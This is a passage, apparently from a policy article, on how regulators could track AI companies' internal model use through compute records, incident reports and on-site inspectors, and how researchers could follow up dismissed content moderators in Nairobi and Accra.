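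Records of computing power would show how much went to training and running models that the public never saw. A company's description of a model as "research" would matter less if these records showed thousands of employees relying on it every day. Kwon and Casper suggest that oversight could begin when the total computing power used to run a model passes a set limit, since the total is easier to verify than what the model is used for. They admit that such a limit might catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

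Incident reports should cover unreleased models and specify whether the harm arose in training, testing, internal use or public use. The California and New York laws already require reports to note any connection with internal use. But reported incidents could rise because more things were going wrong or only because more companies were reporting them, and the reports would still leave out normal operations. Researchers would need to compare the number of incidents with the amount of internal use.

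Someone also has to be able to check the records. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with direct access to monitoring data. AI developers could reasonably object that inspectors might leak trade secrets, but regulators of drugs, banks and nuclear plants already handle confidential information. Inspectors would also need records from smaller developers and contractors, because work that has moved elsewhere won't appear in large companies' records.

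Finding out what happened to the workers is simpler. The court case in Nairobi names more than 180 dismissed moderators, and Sama has records of the 1,108 people it laid off in 2026. Researchers could ask them what work they found, what it paid and how their health had changed, and ask the same questions of the people who now do the work in Accra.
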